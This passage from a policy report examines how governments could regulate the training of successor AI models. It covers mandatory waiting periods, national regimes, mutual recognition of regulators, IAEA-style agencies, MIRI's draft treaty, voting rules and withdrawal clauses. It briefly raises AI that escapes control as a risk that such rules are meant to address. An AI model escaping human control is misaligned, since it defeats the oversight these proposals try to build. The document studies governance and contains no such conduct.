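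The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes. How much any such wait would slow a company depends on how much better the new model is at research, because the old one can keep working in the meantime:

delay = wait × (1 − time needed with the new model ÷ time needed with the old model)

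Suppose the next model would take 200 days to develop with the old model's help and 150 with the new one's. A 60-day wait then delays it by 15 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by three and a half. If the new model could cut the work to 50 days, the 60-day wait would delay the next model by 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect on gradual improvement and slows development most when AI suddenly becomes much better at AI research, which is when a regulator would most need time for tests. But the wait ends even if the tests go badly, so someone would still need the power to extend it.

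David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. In this case, the worry is that Anthropic, a rich company, is asking for rules that it can afford and smaller competitors cannot. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (The Patriot Post, 2026) likewise asks who would benefit most. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

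Some evidence supports the suspicion. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

The charge fits the waiting period less well. The wait would most hold back a company whose newest model greatly speeds up its research, and small companies that train no frontier models would not have to wait. Anthropic has also already put itself at some disadvantage by delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It took these steps voluntarily and could reverse them.

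A better answer to the charge of regulatory capture is to keep companies from writing the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. These groups want stricter regulation than the companies have accepted so far, and the risk of capture is a reason to distrust Anthropic's drafts but not the groups' proposals.

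### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers, run its own evaluations and order a model withdrawn from the market.

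The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before training a model. The European Commission may learn of a training run before it ends, and the developer has to consider risks that arise during development, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to respond. The Act also generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only to build a successor could probably stay outside the Act.

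China has something closer to a licensing system, but it applies to public services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The company applies through the provincial office, which can test the model and demand changes. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice the company needs approval to launch. The tests mostly concern the model's output, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use such models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover training a successor model internally.

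A set of Chinese ethics rules from 2023 comes closest to an exception. It requires expert review of research on algorithms able to mobilise public opinion. The rules show that Chinese regulators can step in before a system exists, although they were not written with successor training in mind. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰网 reported. These standards could cover training, but the announcement does not establish that developers will need approval for it.

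The United Kingdom has capable testers but no licensing law for them to apply. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, some before release, by agreement with the developers. The institute can warn the government about a model but cannot stop a company from training, using or releasing it.

### What a national regulator can and cannot do

The June order is good evidence that national authority is enforceable. Anthropic complied at once, and no international body has comparable power over an American company. A national regulator can also demand secrets that a company would not show foreign inspectors, and can prosecute officials who leak them. It is much less clear that a national regulator would be both fast and fair. Commerce acted quickly partly because it did not have to publish its reasons or hold a hearing. A regulator that had to do both would be slower, though it could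 still order a short emergency halt and hear the company afterwards.

A government may also be too lenient with its own companies, which bring it tax revenue and military advantages, especially if it fears that a foreign rival would catch up during a delay. It may also be harsh to a company it dislikes. Nothing known about the June order proves favouritism, but because its text is secret, outsiders cannot check whether Commerce would have treated another developer the same way. Published criteria and court review would help with unfair refusals but would do less about unjustified approvals, because an approved company has no reason to sue.

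National law has more trouble dealing with harm abroad. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU's own market and people, and the June order cut off customers around the world whose governments had no say in it. A legislature could tell its regulator to take foreign harm into account. The US Congress did something similar in the Clean Air Act. That law lets the Environmental Protection Agency act against American pollution that endangers people in another country, if that country gives the United States essentially the same rights, but the agency has hardly ever used this power.

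## Mutual recognition and checks on foreign regulators

Mutual recognition requires less of a government than an international agency would, because it leaves every decision with the national regulators. But each government needs a way to tell whether foreign regulators' reviews are real.

Suppose two countries both require approval for training successor AI models. They first agree on common standards, such as which runs need approval and what evidence developers must submit. Each then assesses the other's regulator, looking at its legal powers, staff and past decisions. If both are satisfied, they begin recognizing each other's approvals. They keep monitoring each other afterwards, and either can withdraw.

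Most of the training runs that A approves would take place entirely in A, so B would seldom need to decide whether to host one. B's recognition of A's reviews matters more because it gives B a reason to keep restraining its own companies. If B stopped trusting those reviews, it couldn't halt a run in A, but it could tell its own developers that they no longer had to wait.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

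If ten countries all assessed each other, they would need 90 assessments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single assessor instead, an International AI Organization. It would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulatory systems, rather than companies or models. A state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. In the paper's sketch, states would license large AI developers, models above a compute threshold (for example, 10^24 FLOP) and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Developers would give their regulator details of a model before building it.

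Trade rules would back up the certificates. Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. In the stronger version, a state must adopt these restrictions to be certified. Governments usually prefer to let others punish a violator. Under this rule, the punishment would happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

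A country that failed to review the internal training of successor models could lose its certificate, and with it the market for all its AI products, even if those models were never sold. However, the plan leaves out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid a review by moving a successor project into its defence ministry.

Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor national regimes and eventually inspect data centres itself, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The main incentive for states to get certified would be access to chips. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state without a certified regime. Stockpiling wouldn't get around this for long, because new chips overtake old ones within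 a few years. The agreement would also need few members, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

A chip embargo works slowly, though. A country could keep using the chips it already owns, and might train several successors before the shortage affected it. An embargo also gives other countries little leverage over the United States, where many of the leading developers are. Taiwan could withhold chips from American companies, but that is hard to imagine. Trager's import rule has a similar problem, since countries that decertified the United States would give up products built on many of the best models. Both plans would probably work best on countries that do not yet build frontier models but want to.

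Belfield himself worries about smuggling and about resentment in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but had no comparable regulation when he wrote in 2024.

### How recognition works for medicines

The United States and the European Union already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They first agreed to do so in 1998 but never fully implemented that agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). A revised version took effect in November 2017.

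The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to assess the regulator in each EU country separately, because, as the FDA explains, national authorities have some discretion in how they apply EU law. The text of the agreement, which the US Trade Representative publishes as USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, sets out seven criteria. They include the legal power to inspect, sufficient resources, trained inspectors and proper handling of conflicts of interest. Each regulator had to send the FDA:

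- the report of an audit that FDA staff had been free to observe, with three months' notice
- four of its own inspection reports
- its procedures and its inspectors' training records
- a list of the factories it oversees
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest

The FDA then had 70 days from receiving the translations. It recognised the last regulator, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019, four days before the agreement could have lapsed. FDAnews' *FDA Agrees to Accept Inspections for All 28 EU Member States* puts the effort at five years. Veterinary medicines took until May 2026. An AI agreement would involve far fewer regulators, at least at first, but factory inspectors had long-established standards to work from, whereas AI regulators would have to agree on the tests while developers kept changing the models.

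Under the agreement, a side that accepts an inspection document relies only on its factual findings. The FDA still decides for itself whether Americans may buy the drug. Either side may reject a particular document if it gives reasons, inspect a factory itself in exceptional cases, or suspend its recognition of a regulator.

Governments could copy this for successor training. B would accept A's findings about a model's test results and the company's security, but decide for itself whether the risk was tolerable. That would be easier to agree on than full recognition of approvals, but it would not settle the hardest disagreement, because two governments can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether training should go ahead.

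### The 737 MAX

Reints (2019) explains in *Canadian and European Regulators to Certify Boeing 737 Max Changes* that countries certify the aircraft built on their territory, and others usually trust the result. A 2008 agreement lets the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) streamline their checks of each other's approvals, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The second agency "validates" the first one's work, typically without repeating all of it (FAA, 2017).

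In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX and EASA validated it. The aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. When that sensor failed, MCAS activated repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

After the crashes, the FAA invited experts from nine foreign aviation authorities to join a review of what had gone wrong. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The FAA's oversight office was short of specialists, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had also changed MCAS without updating all the certification documents. The reviewers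 thought delegation, which most aviation authorities practise, could be safe if the authority stayed closely involved.

The European check didn't catch the problem either. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to the agency as new or critical. Its staff concentrated on the new features they had been shown, such as the engines and cockpit displays. A second review adds little protection if the company and the first regulator decide what it covers. The same could easily happen with successor training. If a developer described a new training method as a minor change and its own regulator believed it, the foreign regulator might never ask about the method.

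EASA kept relying on the FAA after the first crash, and adopted the FAA's emergency instructions to pilots the day they were issued. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, EASA on March 12 and the FAA only on March 13. EASA then did its own review, which took about 20 of its experts about 20 months. They found that damage to one bundle of wires could also have pushed the nose down, a danger the original certification should have eliminated. Independent review evidently can find what a trusted regulator missed, but a 20-month review would be too slow for a three-month training run.

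AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reports that EASA's head, Patrick Ky, said the agency could not check every analysis manufacturers produce but had to see everything critical to safety. EASA now keeps a list of topics that need special attention when it validates American aircraft, and EASA (2025) added multicore processors to that list. A partner in an AI agreement could keep a similar list so that it would not depend on the developer to tell it what was new.

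Withdrawing trust has political consequences even among allies. Ky told the European Parliament that the agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in American projects, and that the agency would now act more independently, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Two US congressmen then asked the transportation secretary to confirm that this didn't violate the agreement, the International Federation of Airworthiness reported.

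### Telling a real review from a stamped file

The weak review of the 737 MAX became known only after two crashes. Governments would want to find out much sooner if a foreign regulator were approving the training of successor models without really examining it.

Countries that rely on a foreign regulator could begin by auditing it. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee aviation and publishes how far each one complies with its standards, as Trager and colleagues describe. Other countries can act on shortcomings. The US Federal Aviation Administration also does its own assessments, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short. For AI, an audit would show whether the regulator has the legal power to refuse a training run and enough staff who understand the research, but it would show much less about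 whether the regulator uses that power.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, tries to close this gap. It evaluates whether authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes, as well as whether the right laws exist, and puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list. Evaluators of an AI regulator might similarly check whether its reviews had ever changed how a company trained a model. But a government that knows when the auditors are coming can tidy its files, borrow specialists and rehearse answers. The medicines agreement calls for an audit only every five or six years, and an AI regulator might deal with many generations of models between audits.

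Foreign observers could also sit in on a review. They would see whether officials ask for missing data and understand the company's answers, which a regulator without competent staff would find difficult to fake. Still, a regulator could hold a thorough review in front of the observers after a minister had already decided the outcome, or be rigorous only in the cases they attend. Letting the observers choose the case at short notice would help. The company would object that the observers might learn how to build a better model, so they would probably have to leave the room for some of the most informative parts.

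Partners should ask for records of refusals too. A regulator that has never refused, delayed or changed anything looks suspicious, although companies may simply be withdrawing weak applications once officials raise doubts. The records therefore need to include withdrawn applications and the conditions attached to approvals. Refusals are fairly easy to stage. A friendly company could submit a hopeless plan for the regulator to turn down, or the regulator could be strict with small developers and lenient with the national champion. A condition that seriously burdens the leading developer, such as a pause of several weeks in the middle of a run, would be much better evidence.

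Sharing refusals could also support a "no undercut" policy, which members of some export-control groups follow so that a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another. The same policy would stop a developer that A had refused from applying in B.

All these checks depend on what the regulator chooses to show. Embedded evaluators would see what the company does. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any commitment to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models, and Anthropic has committed to admitting them. An international agreement could also have them report to partner governments. Those governments would then find out if a regulator had approved a run based on a false description, for instance if the company used more compute than it had declared or gave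 its agents more freedom than it had admitted.

Few governments would welcome evaluators who report abroad, because they are in a good position to spy. American export law could also be an obstacle, since the June order against Anthropic treated access by a foreign person as requiring a licence. One compromise would be to let evaluators send only yes-or-no answers to a fixed list of questions, with a copy to the home regulator.

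The arrangement could still fail if a company keeps its most sensitive work on systems the evaluators never see, or if the home government chooses compliant evaluators or threatens honest ones. The agreement should at least treat a sudden loss of access as grounds for suspending recognition.

### Sampling when there are few runs

Partners could also pick past approvals at random and review them again from the original evidence. Suppose a tenth of a regulator's approvals are shams and the partners re-examine ten cases from a long list. The chance that they pick at least one sham is

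1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. They would need 29 cases to raise it to 95%. Four cases, the number of inspection reports that the FDA asked of each European regulator, would give only 34%, even if someone had chosen them at random.

These figures assume that the partners recognise every sham they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one with ten cases falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This matters for successor training because a well-written file can make a superficial review look thorough. The partners would have to rerun some of the tests, which requires access to the model.

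There may also be too few frontier runs for sampling to work well. If a country had five leading developers and each trained two frontier models a year, its regulator would approve at most ten runs a year and take almost three years to accumulate 29 cases. If one of a single year's ten approvals were a sham, partners who re-examined three of them would have a 30% chance of picking it. To be certain of picking it, they would have to re-examine all ten, and recognition would then save them no work.

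Random sampling is better at catching a regulator that is careless in general than one that cheats selectively. A government that wanted to cheat would probably review nine runs properly and approve the tenth, the one it hoped would put it ahead, without proper scrutiny. A sensible compromise would be to re-examine every run above a high threshold and sample the smaller ones, although the partners would then repeat much of the most difficult work. None of this helps with runs that a developer hides from every regulator, because there would be no files on them to check.

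### Weak regulators and complicit ones

A weak regulator may approve a dangerous training run because it lacks the staff, knowledge or independence to review the run properly. A complicit regulator knows that the run should not go ahead and approves it anyway, perhaps on its government's orders. The two can look the same from abroad, because both may keep thin files, approve runs quickly and rarely refuse them. Judging by the international review, the FAA was weak in the case of the 737 MAX.

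Most existing audits are designed to detect weakness. The FDA's criteria largely cover powers, resources and training. The questionnaire on conflicts of interest comes closer to testing for complicity, but a senior official at the audited regulator completes and signs it. A complicit regulator may well do better in an audit than a weak one. If partners sent both a test application with planted errors, the weak regulator would miss some, while a complicit one with excellent staff might find them all.

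A regulator's response to criticism probably helps show whether it is weak or complicit. A weak regulator has reason to accept help, and partners can give it. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, Trager and colleagues report. The organisation they propose would also monitor companies on behalf of states that couldn't afford a capable regulator. Training a complicit regulator would improve its paperwork but not its enforcement. Partners would need evidence from outside its control, such as reports from embedded evaluators, and would have to be ready to suspend recognition.

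### Allies and rivals

Existing agreements mostly connect countries that already trust each other. The FDA's partners in recognising medicines inspections are the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The Center for Biosimilars reported that the EU had similar arrangements with Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan and Switzerland when its agreement with the United States took effect. The FDA said it wanted to free its inspectors for "higher risk countries". Recognition saves effort where there is little reason to suspect cheating. Allies are also more likely to share intelligence, and many have courts and newspapers that can expose a government's lies.

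Rivals can sometimes recognise and check each other's approvals, as they do in aviation. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, and Chinese experts took part in the international review of the 737 MAX. But a government has little to gain from certifying an airliner that is likely to crash, whereas it might think it had much to gain from approving a risky successor model that would put it ahead of a rival. If both governments came to believe that such a model would probably escape control, their interests would be closer to those in aviation, and each would have less reason to approve one.

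The threat of withdrawing recognition would also be weaker between the United States and China, because Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips and has less left to take away. Belfield says his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access by accepting checks. However, the United States would then have to trust a Chinese certificate enough to supply the chips China would need to break the agreement. He thinks it more likely that American allies would form the agency without China. Such a group could agree on common reviews and stop its own developers from looking for the most lenient regulator, but its members would still have to worry about a Chinese training run that none of them had checked.

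## An international agency with power to refuse training

An agency that included both the United States and China could check Chinese training runs, which a group of allies cannot do. The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it has no power to refuse a country's nuclear programme.

### What the IAEA does

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA checks states' declarations of nuclear material under its safeguards. Each facility counts and measures all the nuclear material it holds and reports the type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares these reports with its inspectors' findings and calculates whether any material is missing. It also uses public sources and information that states volunteer about each other. About once a year, it decides whether each state has met its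 obligations.

If the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds a breach, it reports to its 35-state Board of Governors, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, reported to both bodies after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, as he recalled in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2025).

The IAEA does not license national nuclear programmes. A state that wants to build a reactor or enrich uranium needs the consent of its own authorities, and the agency checks that the nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. The agency also has little power over the most advanced nuclear states, because the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

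An "IAEA for AI" with a veto over training would be much stronger than the IAEA itself, and it would have to bind the leading countries above all. It would be closer to the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### From shared standards to refusal

The weakest kind of agency would only set shared standards. An agency with inspectors could also check whether developers follow them. A stronger agency could order a coordinated slowdown, and the strongest could refuse an individual training run while others went ahead.

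The plan OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in the Financial Times in July 2026 would give an international body relatively little power. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wants a US-led forum to set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. The threat of losing access would do little to deter a company that trains its own models, though the loss would hurt a country that relies on American ones. Altman cites the IAEA as one precedent for the forum, but the article treats enforcement as the open question because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

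OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment, but the proposal did not list a power to refuse to let training begin. It also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities, backed by a new organisation, which would amount to a coordinated slowdown. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea of an AI agency like the IAEA, but predicts that several overlapping institutions will emerge instead.

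OpenAI was more explicit about a slowdown in June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The paper did not specify who would decide when slowing was needed, or what would happen to a company that did not slow down. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In September Lehane called for compatible standards that would cover when and how development should slow or stop.

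None of these OpenAI proposals includes power over individual training runs. A slowdown is probably easier to negotiate because it treats every developer alike, so no developer is refused a run while a rival is allowed one. But it does little to prevent an unusually dangerous run that stays within the general limit.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a power to refuse individual training runs. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it bans frontier training by default, but its institutions show what an agency with this power might look like.

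The United States and China would found the agreement and be the only initial members of its Executive Council. Other countries could join, and would have a strong reason to, because members would deny outsiders large quantities of AI chips. Countries that joined would not get a vote, though the Council could invite them to some of its discussions. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for IAEA inspections.

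The Council would set policy and the budget, approve special inspections and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It could act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues model it on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board decides by majority vote and no member has a veto.

A Coalition Technical Body under the Director-General would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and keeping the list of approved techniques. In an emergency the Director-General could change the compute thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

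The names vary slightly. One definition in the treaty text calls the technical body "the international authority", and the paper's overview uses "coalition authorities". MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide from May 2026, uses the same names as the treaty's main articles. A more important discrepancy is that, according to the commentary, major revisions require substantial support from the parties, but under the treaty text an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. The United States and China could therefore change the other members' obligations without their consent.

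Any member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Because the Council needs consensus, either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues base the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

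The draft partly makes up for this by letting both founders run their own verification through their intelligence services. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Each could then watch the other closely, but neither would have a right to enter a site the other wanted to keep closed.

A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. These decisions also seem to need consensus, in which case neither founder could be penalised without its own agreement.

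A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also act alone, taking "Protective Actions" that include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Such actions should be a last resort, and the Council would review them only afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate against measured actions.

Under the treaty's definitions, any AI development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A developer that trained above the limit after a refusal could therefore expose its country to attack.

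Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway, and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and abuse harder. That is plausible for a small country facing the two founders together, but it is much harder to believe that the United States would keep its promise not to retaliate if China bombed a data centre in Texas.

The agreement has no end date, but a member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms control treaties. During the notice period, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could still face Protective Actions after it left.

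### An application from filing to appeal

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train a successor model under this draft. South Korea is a member but has no seat on the Council. The training run would far exceed the treaty's compute ceiling, so the company first needs an exemption. The technical body can grant one for purposes such as medical technology, or for any other purpose the Director-General considers safe, but the United States or China can veto the exemption.

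If they let the exemption stand, South Korea files its report on the training run and the technical body reviews it. The American and Chinese inspectors must then each approve.

If the Chinese inspector refuses, the training cannot start, and the draft provides no appeal. South Korea's government could complain about how the agreement was working, but the complaint would go to a Council on which China has a veto. The company could not bring a complaint itself. A fairer procedure would require written reasons and allow an appeal to experts from countries with no stake in the decision, with a deadline short enough for their ruling to still matter.

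Once training has started, either founder can instead veto an order from the technical body to pause the run. The United States could therefore stop a Chinese run from starting and prevent the agency from pausing an American one. This is a serious weakness for successor training because a model's most worrying abilities may appear only during the run.

### How voting rules change the result

More countries might insist on a vote. Suppose the Council had 15 members, including five permanent members with vetoes, like the UN Security Council. The result would depend on the voting rule and on whether a training run needed the Council's approval or could go ahead unless the Council refused it.

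| Voting rule | Approval needed; 11 members favour the run, 4 oppose it, including a permanent member | Run allowed unless refused; 11 members oppose it, 4 favour it, including a permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Does not start | Goes ahead |
| Simple majority | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| Two-thirds majority | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| Nine votes and no veto | Does not start | Goes ahead |

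Under unanimity rules or vetoes, the default outcome stands whenever the Council fails to agree. A single member with a veto can therefore block a run that nearly everyone considers safe if training requires approval, or save a run that nearly everyone considers dangerous if training is allowed by default. If the drafters of an agency meant to prevent dangerous training accepted vetoes, they would also have to require prior approval.

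Unanimity also gets harder with every new member. If each member independently had a 90% chance of approving a particular safe run, two members would both approve it 81% of the time, but all 15 would approve it only about 21% of the time (0.9^15). Real governments influence each other, so the true figure could be quite different, but the calculation shows why a small Council is attractive.

The choice of the next UN secretary-general shows how long vetoes can hold up a decision. A candidate needs the support of nine of the Security Council's 15 members and no opposition from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In leaked results from October 30, Rebeca Grynspan had 11 votes in favour and four against. She had also led the previous poll, in which two veto powers opposed her, as Massoud (2026) reported in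 *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote*. In early December the Council still had not agreed on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). A delay this long would take up a good part of the roughly three months that a frontier training run lasts.

Majority voting would avoid the deadlock, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries, most of which train no frontier models, could outvote them on a programme they consider vital.

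### When the limits should end

Before governments sign an agreement, they will want to know how they can get out of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when limits on training should be relaxed, a question earlier proposals had mostly neglected. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. A great power would then have little reason to stay in the agreement except concern for its reputation.

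A government may change its view of the risks and benefits of AI faster than its views in most other areas. If the agreement did not allow withdrawal, a government that expected its view to change might refuse to sign. One that had already signed might cheat, or openly break the agreement, once it decided the limits no longer served its interests.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. Each condition has some weakness:

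- A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it bears little relation to the danger. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing to race.
- Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the danger best, but experts may disagree about when there has been enough.
- A period without AI incidents is fairly easy to check, but someone who wants to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A quiet period under the limits is also weak evidence that training would be safe without them.
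- A right to withdraw after extraordinary events preserves the most sovereignty, but a country may use it when the danger is as high as ever.

Finke recommends five-year limits. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

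A member could also withdraw with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member would have time to leave before it lost its lead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of how countries have used such clauses before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, though many other members do not recognise that withdrawal.

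The MIRI draft keeps its restrictions in place by default. Scher and colleagues mention possible reasons to lift them, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, but the treaty text contains no such conditions. Raising the ceiling requires the consent of both founders, so either could keep it in place forever. By contrast, the limits in Finke's version end unless the members reach an agreement, so a country that wants to race can hold out for five years.

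Four months' notice of withdrawal also seems too short. A country that still had its chips could train for three months after the notice period and have a new frontier model seven months after announcing its withdrawal. The MIRI draft would prevent this by taking the chips away, but a superpower is unlikely to sign such a clause, and even less likely to obey it while leaving. A notice period of a year, with inspectors staying until the end, might be more realistic.

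### Copied software and the nuclear record

One common objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI is software, which people can copy easily, whereas uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. The British think tank Chatham House and Ian Stewart, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, both raised this in 2023. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called such an agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

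The objection is strong against an agency that tries to control finished models, because it could not count the copies. It is weaker against an agency that controls training, which could count the specialised chips that a frontier run needs.

However, the copying of models is a bigger problem when models do the research. A stolen or openly released model could help design a successor anywhere, and might find methods that need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They left such controls out of their draft because they would be more invasive.

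Another objection concerns the IAEA's own record. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the Syrian government had never declared to the agency. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks nine days later.

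The IAEA did help to expose undeclared nuclear work in Iran, partly with intelligence from member states, and many people credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear powers low. The IAEA was never able to force a state to comply, so it is somewhat unfair to blame it when governments did not act on its reports. An AI agency with a veto over training would have the same problem, because it would depend on governments to enforce its refusals. It would also have to work much faster, since a conclusion that took four years would come many generations of models too late.

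Krawec thinks critics have rejected the nuclear comparison at too general a level, and instead examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one. A database of public information is among the easiest to transfer to AI. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting is moderately difficult to transfer, because it depends on companies' willingness to disclose information such as their computing use.

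Krawec rates an inventory of the hardware in each data centre as hard to introduce, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Founding an international agency would provide that body, which weakens this difficulty as an argument against one. An agency with a veto would also need the inventory more than any other tool. A public database might reveal a new data centre, but the agency couldn't tell whether a company had obeyed a refusal without knowing where the chips are.

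### What existing bodies can do now

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others exchange views, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a company or refuse a training run.

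In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese government said the organisation would promote cooperation, help developing countries benefit from AI and bring national rules and standards closer together. Countries could use it to agree on standards for successor training, but the proposal did not include a power to refuse such training.

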